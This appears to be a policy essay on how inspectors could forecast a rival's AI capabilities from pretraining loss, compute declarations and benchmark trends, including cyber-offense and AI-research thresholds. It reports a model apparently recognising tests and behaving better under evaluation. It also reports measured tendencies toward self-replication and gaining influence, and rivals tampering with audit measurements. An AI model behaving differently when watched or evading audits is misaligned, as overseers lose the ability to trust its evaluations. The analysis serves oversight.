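The first column shows the error from a constant guess, for comparison. On MMLU, that error was only 3.9 points because scores varied so little among these models, and knowing the exact loss reduced it by just 0.3 points. On the two ARC tests, CommonsenseQA and HellaSwag, knowing the loss reduced the error by between a third and a half. On every benchmark, early scores from the target model reduced the error more than its exact loss did.

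The S-curve's errors were about four times as large for the Pythia models and OLMo-Hybrid-7B as for runs that differed from the reference runs only in their random seed. This comparison comes closest to measuring how much accuracy an outsider loses by not knowing the training recipe. It probably overstates the loss for a well-prepared inspector, because most of these models were also much larger than any reference run and OLMo-Hybrid has a different kind of architecture. An inspector might have reference models closer to the rival's in size and design.

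Public test results can help a little. A single scaling law usually fails across model families, so *Sloth* (2024) combines leaderboard results from many families and tests to estimate a few underlying skills, and predicts a model's scores from its size and amount of training text. An inspector could do the same for a rival that has already released models, but the older results could be misleading for a secret model trained on a new data mixture.

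### Why the data mixture stays hidden

A rival can add data on software flaws while hardly changing its model's general loss, and even the best loss forecasts are too imprecise to detect such a small change. *Meta Models* (2026) reports some of the most accurate forecasts so far, using the smaller Delphi models to predict the loss of the seven largest runs. The average error was 0.0093 nats (the usual unit of loss, based on natural logarithms), about half that of the Delphi team's own forecast. Although all the runs used the same training recipe, the error grew from 0.005 nats for runs of 10^21 FLOP to 0.032 nats for the run of 10^23 FLOP.

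Suppose that 1% of the text used to measure the loss of a rival's model is about software flaws, and that the rival adds training data which lowers the loss on that 1% by 0.2 nats per token. If nothing else changes, the average loss falls by 0.002 nats, which is about a fifth of the average error in those forecasts and too small for an inspector to notice. But the same data makes a typical 20-token command from such text about 55 times as likely (e^(0.2 × 20)). The model could therefore become much better at writing exploits while its measured efficiency hardly changes.

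A developer forecasting its own model can avoid this problem by keeping the pretraining data mixture fixed. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues treat loss as a reliable guide to capability only when the pretraining data stays the same, and they warn that changing the data breaks the connection. They also concede that small experiments have limited power to predict the effects of a change in data, which is what an inspector worries about most.

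Developers sometimes have to rely on other developers' models too. Marin's smaller Delphi models scored no better than chance on some tests, so Marin could not use them to estimate how a lower loss would turn into a higher score. According to van Adrichem and colleagues, the Delphi forecast used other developers' models to make that estimate. A developer trying to predict a new dangerous skill may have to do the same, and would then share some of the outsider's uncertainty about whether those models resemble its own.

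An inspector could recover some of the developer's advantage by negotiating for more than two numbers. A rival might let auditors test early saved versions of a model on its premises, or watch it train a few small models on the full data mixture. Patel and colleagues' measures could be especially practical, because auditors would only need the probabilities the model assigns to recorded expert attacks and wouldn't have to let it attack anything. But the rival would have a reason to tamper with those probabilities, much as a developer can make its pretraining loss look worse than it is, so the auditors would have to check that they were measuring the real model.

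## How much capability differs between models with the same pretraining loss

An inspector with no access to a rival's model can still calculate its pretraining loss from compute and efficiency. If that loss determined what the finished model can do, the inspector would need little else. Du and colleagues found some support for this idea, since pretrained models with equal loss did about equally well on their tests, whatever the models' size. But developers now do far more to a model after pretraining than they did a few years ago. In late 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief science officer publicly disagreed about how much of a model's ability its loss still explains.

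### The case for loss as a common measure

Jakub Pachocki published the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models, back to GPT-3.5, on 22 November 2026. He argues that most modern AI techniques use an intelligence that comes from one simple process, even though from a distance they look like separate techniques for separate skills. That process is training a network to predict, or equivalently to compress, a huge amount of text. If he is right, the best single measure of progress is how well the network predicts.

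*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) shows how to calculate loss using the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model "I really like" and records the probability it assigns to "chocolate", then does the same for every other token. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 40% would have a loss of 0.92, and one that gave 47% would have a loss of 0.76. Those are close to the losses of GPT-4 and GPT-6.2 Astra on OpenAI's own code.

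According to 机器之心, Pachocki favours loss because it sums up a broad range of abilities in one number and doesn't saturate the way benchmarks do when models approach full marks. Loss could also give early warning of abilities that nobody has tested for, and developers can measure it before starting RL, which may carry risks of its own. He proposes that developers commit to common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor their models.

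Pachocki also links levels of loss to abilities. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), from the news aggregator overfeed.news, reports that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and that he expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70. OpenAI already has an unreleased model at 0.732. But the link with mathematics describes a model that already existed, and "transformative capabilities" is too vague for an inspector to know whether they will include cyberattack.

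Larsen and colleagues list four weaknesses that Pachocki himself concedes:

- Losses are hard to compare between developers.
- A loss isn't a result that people can act on directly, in the way that a successful simulated attack would be.
- It leaves out advances made outside pretraining.
- Nobody knows how low the loss can go.

How much a given fall in loss means depends on the scaling law's irreducible loss, E, which is unknown. A fall from 0.80 to 0.70 removes an eighth of the reducible loss if E is zero, but a third if E is 0.50.

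### The kink in OpenAI's curve

METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, soon analysed the 13 values in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). It fitted two straight lines to them, leaving out OpenAI's unreleased model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. The drop from GPT-4's 0.91 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 would have taken nearly seven years at the old rate, but takes less than one at the new rate.

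机器之心 reports that METR estimated the fall in loss had accelerated by 4 to 10 times, but found no acceleration of that size in the capability index. The number of index points that correspond to a given fall in loss had therefore changed. An inspector who used loss to measure capability would have expected capability to accelerate about as much as the fall in loss did.

A plausible explanation comes from gw (2026), who argues in *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. In gw's account, OpenAI then combined two years of accumulated research in a model code-named Spud in about March 2026, and had enough spare compute to follow it with larger runs. gw considers this the default explanation until someone offers a better one, not an established fact.

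Mowshowitz points out that pretraining loss hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models, apart from GPT-4.5, which was larger. An inspector who watched only the loss would have thought that OpenAI was making very little progress.

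A change of tokenizer may explain part of the flat stretch. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a tokenizer called cl100k, and GPT-4o switched to o200k. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary usually cuts text into fewer, longer tokens, which are harder to predict. Suppose a file has 1,000 tokens under the old tokenizer and 950 under the new one, and an older and a newer model each have a total loss of 910 on the whole file. The two models predict the file equally well, but the average loss per token is 0.910 for the older model and 0.958 for the newer one. If OpenAI did not correct for this, GPT-4o and its successors improved on GPT-4 by more than the curve shows.

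Another weakness is that OpenAI's held-out dataset, meaning text kept out of training, is small, as OpenAI admits. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible.

The dataset also comes from OpenAI's codebase, so a model could do better on it simply because its training data contained more similar code. For this reason, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, compared models by their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of their loss on a fixed dataset. They trained small models on every combination of training recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, better data made training 12 times as compute-efficient, and better training recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. They note that data may matter less for large models. But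 if the pattern holds at all at the frontier, much of the progress in pretraining comes from changes in data, which make losses harder to compare.

### Equal losses, unequal scores

Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own losses. He objects mainly to using loss as the basis for a limit. His strongest evidence is a comparison of loss with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table gives the figures reported by 机器之心.

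| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Losses can be compared only among the OpenAI models or among the Claude models. The doubt about tokenizers hardly affects the comparison, because all four OpenAI models came after the tokenizer switch. The losses are close enough to suggest that GPT-4o, o1 and o3 share a pretrained network or nearly do, and the three Sonnets may too. If so, the comparison is a good test of what post-training can add, because pretraining was about the same.

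From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best scores on its own index were rising by about 14 points a year, so 22 points equals roughly 1.6 years of frontier progress. Epoch AI's *frontier ai capabilities accelerated* gives a rate of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards. At the slower rate, the gap would equal almost three years. The recent trend on Anthropic's index is much steeper. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) uses 29 points a year, which would make the gap equal to about nine months.

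Epoch AI's trend also applies only approximately to Anthropic's index. Both organizations' indexes use item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty from the whole set of scores. But according to a page of notes titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic added many benchmarks of its own, and its data overlaps little with the public data. Scores on one index therefore do not translate directly into scores on the other.

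The three Sonnets span a smaller range of 10.5 points, equal to about nine months of frontier progress. Anthropic released them over eight months, from June 2024 to February 2025, and their pretraining loss did not change.

Loss can even rank models in the wrong order of capability. GPT-4.5's loss was clearly lower than o3's, but GPT-4.5 scored 12 points lower. A loss limit set between 0.876 and 0.902 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

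### A lower bound but not an upper one

Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capability but not an upper bound. A network that predicts text well has absorbed a lot of knowledge and skill, and ordinary post-training will bring out at least some of it. How much more capable a developer can make the same network depends on methods that the loss doesn't reflect. The lower bound isn't strict, because a developer could do the post-training badly or skip it.

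The lower bound seems to rise as loss falls. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were chat models without the long reasoning of o1 and o3, and GPT-4.5 had a loss 0.028 lower than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher. If that rate held, a model without such reasoning would need a loss of about 0.84 to match o3.

Under the scaling law with the illustrative exponent of 0.05 used earlier, lowering the loss from 0.904 to 0.84 takes about 4 times the effective compute if the irreducible loss is zero, and about 31 times if it is 0.5. These rough figures come from only two models, but they suggest that an efficiency multiplier based on loss alone could underestimate the effective compute of a developer with strong RL by a large factor.

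More recent Claude models give a less discouraging picture of loss. 机器之心 reports both figures for seven models from 2026, three of them unreleased.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
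| Internal model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

A straight line fitted to these seven points rises by about 5.6 index points for every 0.01 that the loss falls. The line is typically off by about 2 index points, and by 2.6 at most. So for one developer over a few months, general capability was closely related to loss. But Anthropic was also improving its post-training over those months, so the slope probably includes some gains that came from post-training rather than from lower loss.

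The same line predicts older models' scores poorly. Extended to a loss of 0.279, it gives a score of about 155, which is 15 points too high for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 25 too high for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Part of this error may come from extrapolating a straight line too far, but most of it probably reflects better post-training in 2026. If so, an inspector who had learned the relationship from the Sonnets would have badly underestimated the Fable models.

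It therefore matters whether a rival has already scaled up RL for reasoning. In the comment thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist breaks down the trend in Epoch AI's capability index by company. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, with the first reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that RL caused the same speed-up at both companies at different times, although many people attribute Anthropic's to coding agents that help with AI research. If nostalgebraist is right, an inspector who used one company's past to interpret the other's loss during 2025 would have misjudged that company's capabilities, even with perfect measurements.

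### How reinforcement learning adds ability

The kind of RL used to train reasoning models uses problems whose answers a program can check, and the model attempts each one many times. According to Raschka, pretraining gives the model knowledge, post-training lets it use that knowledge, and the surrounding software (the tools and the loop that runs them) lets it apply the knowledge to a task.

Suppose a pretrained model solves a hard programming problem on 1 attempt in 100. In a sense it can already solve the problem, since 100 attempts would include at least one success 63% of the time, but nobody would rely on it. If RL makes every successful solution 60 times as likely, the model succeeds on 60 attempts in 100.

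A gain this large would barely change the loss, even if the developer measured the loss after RL and on those same solutions. Making a solution 60 times as likely adds ln 60, or about 4.1, to its log probability. Over a solution of 1,000 tokens, that lowers the average loss by only about 0.004 per token. A few decisions, such as which approach to try, can determine whether an attempt succeeds, while most tokens are routine and were already easy to predict.

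A good pretrained network still matters in the same example, because RL needs some successes to learn from. If the developer runs 64 attempts at each problem, a network that succeeds once in 100 attempts has a 47% chance of succeeding at least once, while one that succeeds once in 10,000 has a 0.6% chance. RL could therefore widen the capability gap between two pretrained networks, even if their developers use equally good RL methods.

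RL could improve a skill such as cyberattack more than it improves general capability. Developers can train a model directly on breaking into a practice network because the result can be checked. A 22-point difference on a broad index is an average over tasks where RL helped a lot and tasks where it hardly changed performance.

### Spending more compute at run time

A reasoning model such as o1 also uses more compute on each question, because it writes out many intermediate steps before it answers. Pachocki notes in his post that this does not lower the loss, according to overfeed.news. When a tester measures loss, the model has to give a probability for the next token immediately. To predict the product of two large numbers, it would have to do the whole multiplication at once, whereas writing down the partial products first would make each step easy.

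According to 机器之心, Kaplan accepts OpenAI's finding that models can complete more tasks without a written chain of reasoning as their loss falls. This is evidence for Pachocki's view that loss measures something real, but it is less relevant to inspectors because most of the attacks they worry about leave a model plenty of time to reason.

One trained model can therefore have many scores. Raschka (2026) notes in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 comes in three sizes, each with five or six settings for how much reasoning to do. The highest setting of the Sol version also divides the work among four subagents, copies of the model working in parallel. Changing the setting does not change the pretraining loss.

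An inspector could allow for extra run-time compute if it stopped helping at a known point, but Tillman (2026) argues in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* that this point has moved. Early reasoning models such as o1 and the Chinese model R1 probably gained little from reasoning for longer than they had in training. Some newer models keep improving far beyond their training lengths, for example at a million tokens or more after training with chains of reasoning up to 100,000 tokens long. Tillman calls this compute extrapolation and believes that developers learned to achieve it only within the past year, and perhaps only for some kinds of task.

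His definition ignores rare exceptions. Let N be an amount of compute per task such that 99% of the training compute went to tasks that used N or less. A model shows compute extrapolation if its performance keeps rising when it uses more than N at run time. Tillman describes the effect with two numbers. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which improvement stops, and the slope compares the gain beyond N with the gain that the earlier trend would predict:

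slope = (actual score − score at N) / (predicted score − score at N)

For example, suppose a model succeeds on 40% of attacks with N, and the trend below N predicts 60% with ten times as much. If the model reaches 55%, it has gained 15 percentage points instead of the predicted 20, so the slope is 15/20, or 0.75. Tillman thinks many models may have no clear ceiling, or one thousands or even a million times above N.

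Knowing the rival's total training compute doesn't help an inspector find N, because the total doesn't show how the developer divided it among tasks. Even testers with access to the model may never see its best performance if they can use only ten times N for each attempt and an attacker can use a thousand times N.

### Would declaring reinforcement-learning compute help?

One answer to Kaplan is that his examples are evidence against using pretraining loss to predict capability, but not against using training compute. A full declaration of training compute would include the operations used in RL, so the figure for o3 would be larger than the figure for GPT-4o even though their pretraining losses match.

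The declaration would reveal that a developer had begun to use RL on a large scale, which pretraining loss doesn't show. That is the main thing an inspector would have needed to know about OpenAI in 2024. The declaration would also be harder to evade by moving work between stages, because it would count the compute used in both. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's warning that, under a limit on pretraining loss, a developer could move ordinary text prediction into the RL stage. The declaration would still include that compute.

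A single figure for training compute can hide how it was split between pretraining and RL. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developer A uses 3 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining and 1 × 10^25 for RL, while developer B uses 20 × 10^25 and 0.2 × 10^25. B's total is five times A's, but A's model could easily be more capable, much as o3 outscored the larger GPT-4.5. Reporting pretraining and RL compute separately would show that A used a quarter of its compute for RL and B only 1%.

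Even when pretraining and RL compute are listed separately, a given amount of either doesn't add a fixed amount of capability. A model that solves 1 problem in 10 gets ten times as many successes from the same number of attempts as one that solves 1 in 100, so RL compute adds more capability when pretraining is better. Capability also depends on what the model practises. Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments, the simulated tasks in which a model trains, according to 机器之心. The operation count would be about the same whether 10 or 1,000 of them involved breaking into computer networks.

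Some of the relevant compute isn't part of the training run. A developer may use a lot of compute on experiments that find a better RL recipe, or on generating synthetic data. Whoever uses the model decides how much compute to use at run time.

An account of all a company's compute would reveal more. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly disclose how they use all their compute and that an independent auditor verify the figures. Its example company uses 64% of its compute for research and development of capabilities and 19% for serving customers, and also states how much of the customer-serving compute produced outputs it trained on. This helps because generating attempts for RL looks much like answering customers, and a rival could try to pass one off as the other. But the 64% isn't broken down by model and stage of training, which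 an inspector would need to estimate what one model can do.

The RL entry might be most useful as a sign that an efficiency estimate based on a rival's earlier models is out of date. If the next declaration shows ten times as much RL as before, the inspector should widen the range.

The published figures don't show how well any of this would work. OpenAI's chart plots loss against dates, and Raschka would like to see it plotted against training FLOP. Outsiders don't know how much pretraining and RL compute GPT-4o and o3 used, so they can't check how much of the 22-point difference they could have predicted from a full declaration.

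### If loss became the limit

All these models were developed when no rule depended on loss. Kaplan expects developers to respond to a limit on loss by training smaller, cheaper networks with much more RL. The range of capability at a given loss would then widen, so an inspector should allow for a gap larger than the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3.

Kaplan also thinks this would be the more dangerous way to build capable models, because intense RL can amplify any mistake in a task's rewards. As preliminary evidence, he cites four recent Claude models that went through post-training together. In automated tests for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, scores fell from 3.19 for the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. He admits that Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four to recognise that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better than it otherwise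 would.

Larsen and colleagues take a position between the two companies. They consider a simple version of Pachocki's idea, in which developers train no model with a lower loss than today's for at least a few months. They think this would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing development, and they would accept a loss limit as part of a larger set of rules. Kaplan likewise wants to keep loss as an early warning and add direct measurements of the finished model (see "How far the safe upper bound lies above the central estimate").

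## Whether dangerous skills follow general capability

Suppose the inspector solves the problems with pretraining loss and learns the rival model's score on a broad capability index. Safety rules usually refer to specific skills, such as breaking into a defended network or helping a beginner make a biological weapon, rather than to an index score. The inspector could estimate those skills from the index if they rose in step with it. This works fairly well for ordinary benchmarks. In 2026, however, cyber skill rose far above its earlier trend, and AI sped up AI research more than specialist forecasters had thought likely. In biology, a trial found that models with high test scores gave beginners little measurable help in the laboratory.

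### Where developers draw the line

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates a model "High" in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets. In biology and chemistry, a model is rated High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 could provide.

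According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the July 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets two conditions for its AI research threshold. Capabilities must be progressing, or Anthropic must expect them to progress, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI automating the work, not from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

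The cyber threshold depends on what a model can do, the biology threshold on what a person can do with a model's help, and the research threshold on how fast a whole company is progressing. A capability index is closest to what the cyber threshold measures.

The inspector must also decide whether a model is above or below each threshold, so a small forecasting error can produce the wrong verdict. If errors follow a bell curve and the forecast lands one standard deviation from the threshold, the model has a 16% chance of being on the other side. The chance is 31% at half a standard deviation and 50% at the threshold itself. In the invented example from the first section, forecast errors for cyber skill had a standard deviation of about 7 index points. Frontier scores have been rising by about 14 points a year, so frontier models would spend about a year within 7 points of any threshold. Throughout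 that year, the inspector's verdict would have at least a 16% chance of being wrong.

Even people with inside access can find it hard to judge whether Anthropic has crossed its AI research threshold. METR spent 11 weeks at the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and estimated that progress was about twice as fast as before, which is almost exactly at the threshold. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on that project, concluded from the same evidence that Anthropic had already crossed it.

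METR had a similar disagreement with Anthropic about earlier models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

### Predicting agent tests from general capability

The leaderboard studies found that one component, roughly general ability, accounts for most of the differences between models' scores. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) checked how well such a measure predicts scores on a test not used to calculate it. They took 38 models with scores on the six leaderboard tests, fitted an S-curve to the older models and used it to predict the newer models' scores. The table gives the root mean square error, a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large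 misses.

| What the forecaster knows about the model | Typical error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| General component of its scores on the other five tests | 6.8 |
| Elo rating, based on people's votes between pairs of answers | 8.0 |
| Pretraining compute | 10.2 |
| Release date | 14.6 |

Pimpale and colleagues adjusted the compute figures for models trained on more text than the best ratio would require. Even with this adjustment, predicting scores from general ability instead of compute cut the typical error by a third. That is a real gain for an inspector, but the remaining error was nearly 7 points. The tests covered knowledge, reasoning and following instructions, which resemble each other more than any of them resembles a cyberattack.

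They also tested complete forecasts of frontier models' test scores, starting from either compute or release date. Some methods predicted the score directly, while others first predicted the general component or the Elo rating. The most accurate method used release date to predict the general component, then used that to predict the score, with a typical error of 8.2 points. The same method starting from compute had a typical error of 10.5 points, and predicting the score directly from compute had one of 11.9. Release date may have done better because it reflects improvements in methods as well as growth in compute. An inspector who knows effective compute has information about both. However, the comparison used very few frontier models, and some of the test periods were only two months long.

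For their real forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues had to leave compute out because most frontier developers no longer disclose it. They used two formulas:

R = c·t + d

Score = 1/(1 + e^(−(a·R + b)))

Here t is the release date, R is the Elo rating of the best models at that date, and a, b, c and d are fitted constants. The first formula is a straight line, and the second is an S-curve fitted separately to each test. One forecast was for a simple agent (a model with a few basic tools), and another was for the best publicly built agents.

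| Test | Simple agent, January 2026 | Best public agent, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs in real software) | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking-contest problems) | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research engineering, where experts score 1) | 0.73 | no forecast |

The software forecast was good. In November 2025, Anthropic reported 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified for Claude Opus 4.5, about 6 points below the forecast for the best agents. The cyber forecast seems to have been too low. Anthropic had already reported 76.5% on Cybench for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports close to 100%. The models had 10 and 30 attempts at each problem, respectively, which makes success easier, so these scores exaggerate the forecast's error. Even so, hacking skill probably rose faster than general ability predicted.

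Pimpale and colleagues forecast that agents would match the experts on RE-Bench around December 2026. Their 95% interval runs from August 2025 to May 2033, which is so wide that the forecast is hard to prove wrong.

Their own tests also revealed a source of error larger than any in the first table. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with their simple agent and 62.2% with the best public one, a difference of 29 points with no change in the model's general ability. An inspector who knows the index still has to guess how good the attacker's agent software will be.

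### Whether skills improve at the same rate

Even if every skill improves with scale, a dangerous one could improve faster than the average. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, propose a way to measure this:

G = γ·F^Δ

G is the model's error on the skill of interest divided by its error on a baseline skill, and F is training compute. The constant γ sets the initial gap. The skill of interest improves faster than the baseline if the exponent Δ is negative and more slowly if it is positive. For example, with Δ = −0.01, G falls by only 2.3% with each tenfold rise in compute, but by 11% over five such rises.

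In one study, researchers trained 255 models on three collections of text, using between 10^18 and 10^20 FLOP for each model. Performance on different academic subjects converged as compute increased. On one collection, the loss on humanities questions was 29% higher than on science questions at 10^18 FLOP but only about 3% higher at 10^20. As models grew, they improved more on Canadian English than on American English, and less on Nigerian and Sri Lankan English. In one set of models, performance on Singaporean English started below performance on Nigerian English and overtook it at about 6 × 10^19 FLOP, so a ranking of skills in small models can reverse in larger ones.

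Across ten regional varieties of English, relative improvement was faster where more English speakers were online when researchers collected the test samples (a correlation of 0.82 to 0.84), probably because those varieties appear more often in training text. Nobody has tested whether hacking works the same way, but if it does, a rival that adds text about software flaws could raise both its models' starting level of hacking skill and the rate at which that skill grows with compute.

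Held and colleagues also tracked what they call AI risk behaviours by measuring how much probability a model gave to the risky answer in 154 sets of questions that Anthropic had published. That probability rose with compute for questions about self-improvement, gaining influence and self-replication. For scheming (secretly pursuing its own aims) and incorrigibility (resisting correction), it stayed flat or fell, by at most 0.39 percentage points per tenfold rise in compute.

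This result shows which answers a model favours and provides very little evidence about its skill. The average probabilities all lay between about 49% and 53%, close to chance, and a model that slightly favours copying itself to another computer may not know how to do it. The models were also far too small to have any threshold skill. An inspector could still use the method by having a reference developer measure the relative exponent for cyber tasks.

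### Cyberattack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) keeps the best public record of AI models' cyber skill over time. It measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a given reliability. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon at 80% reliability was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had revised this to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Over a year, the first rate multiplies the horizon by 2.8 and the second by 5.9.

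AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two models released in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were far above both trends. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes. About half a year later, Mythos Preview completed all six of the institute's tasks longer than eight hours, on every attempt. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours takes 4.9 doublings, which would have taken 39 months at the older rate and 23 at the newer one.

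That comparison is rough, because Sonnet 4.5 may have been below the frontier trend and AISI has few measured human times for the six longest tasks. The exact size of the jump is unknown because the longest task takes 12 hours, so AISI cannot measure how much further the newest models could go. AISI also limited them to 2.5 million tokens per task, since without a limit they succeeded too often for it to calculate a horizon.

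Before April, cyber skill had tracked general software skill quite closely. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software tasks, close to its own estimate of 4.7 months for cyber. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a separate study by Lyptus Research, which found a doubling time of 5.7 months for cyber since 2024. Adding Mythos Preview shortened the software doubling time only from 4.2 to 4.0 months. This suggests that the model's jump was larger in cyber than in software, although one model can shift a fitted trend only slightly.

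Part of such a jump could come from measuring difficulty by how long tasks take people. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 of METR's software tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. A model can therefore progress from 2-minute to 30-minute tasks with little real improvement. If cyber tasks behave similarly, this would explain only the rise from 16 to 30 minutes, which is less than one of the 4.9 doublings.

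Later in 2026, OpenAI's models began to solve a much harder test, Zero Energy. It is the hardest of AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks for a model to attack. Zero Energy has stronger security than earlier ranges and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, while the two Astra models solved it in every completed run. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports 11 successful runs for GPT-6 Astra, whose twelfth run stopped because of an infrastructure fault, and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

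Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in compute. Thesis9 cautions that no security team was defending the network, a setup error gave the model a head start, and OpenAI's safeguards were switched off. The lack of safeguards matters less to an inspector, because a state that trains its own model can leave them out. The missing defenders matter more, because real staff would have had more than five hours to notice the attack.

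Zero Energy doesn't show whether the Astra models were above the earlier trend, because AISI doesn't calculate time horizons from its ranges. A range is a long chain of steps, so a modest gain per step could explain the jump. A model with a true success rate of 78% would also succeed in 12 out of 12 runs about one time in 20. For a threshold about reasonably hardened targets, however, the relevant result is the switch from failure to success, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre treated it that way in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

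Cyber skill also varies by type of task. When AISI tested GLM-5.2, then the strongest downloadable model for cyber tasks, it performed like Claude Opus 4.6 on short tasks but only like the older Opus 4.5 on ranges, which test whole attacks. An inspector who judged its skill at whole attacks from its results on short tasks would have overrated it.

### AI research

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's time horizons, which are measured at 50% reliability on mostly software tasks. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and is now up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks. They estimate that it doubles every 3.6 months, a little faster than the 4.2 months AISI calculated from METR's earlier results. On coding and optimization, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR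 tested.

The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single model's horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied the assumptions about how long people take on each task, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a model could then cross a threshold stated in hours about four months earlier or later than estimated.

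The models were much weaker at research work that no program can check. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch AI's Kelly Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the organisation's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's capability index, met the standard it expects of an employee.

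Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons that others had extrapolated from index scores with internal figures from two AI companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. The extrapolated and internal figures come from different tasks and ways of judging success, so the ratios don't measure forecasting error alone. They still show how badly an inspector could overestimate practical research ability by converting an index score into hours of work.

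These results suggest why some dangerous skills are stronger than the index predicts and others weaker. Reinforcement learning favours skills with checkable results, and Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* warns that progress on other tasks may have accelerated less than its aggregate measures did. An index made mostly of checkable tests would then overstate a model's research judgment, and could understate its hacking ability if the developer had trained it specifically for hacking.

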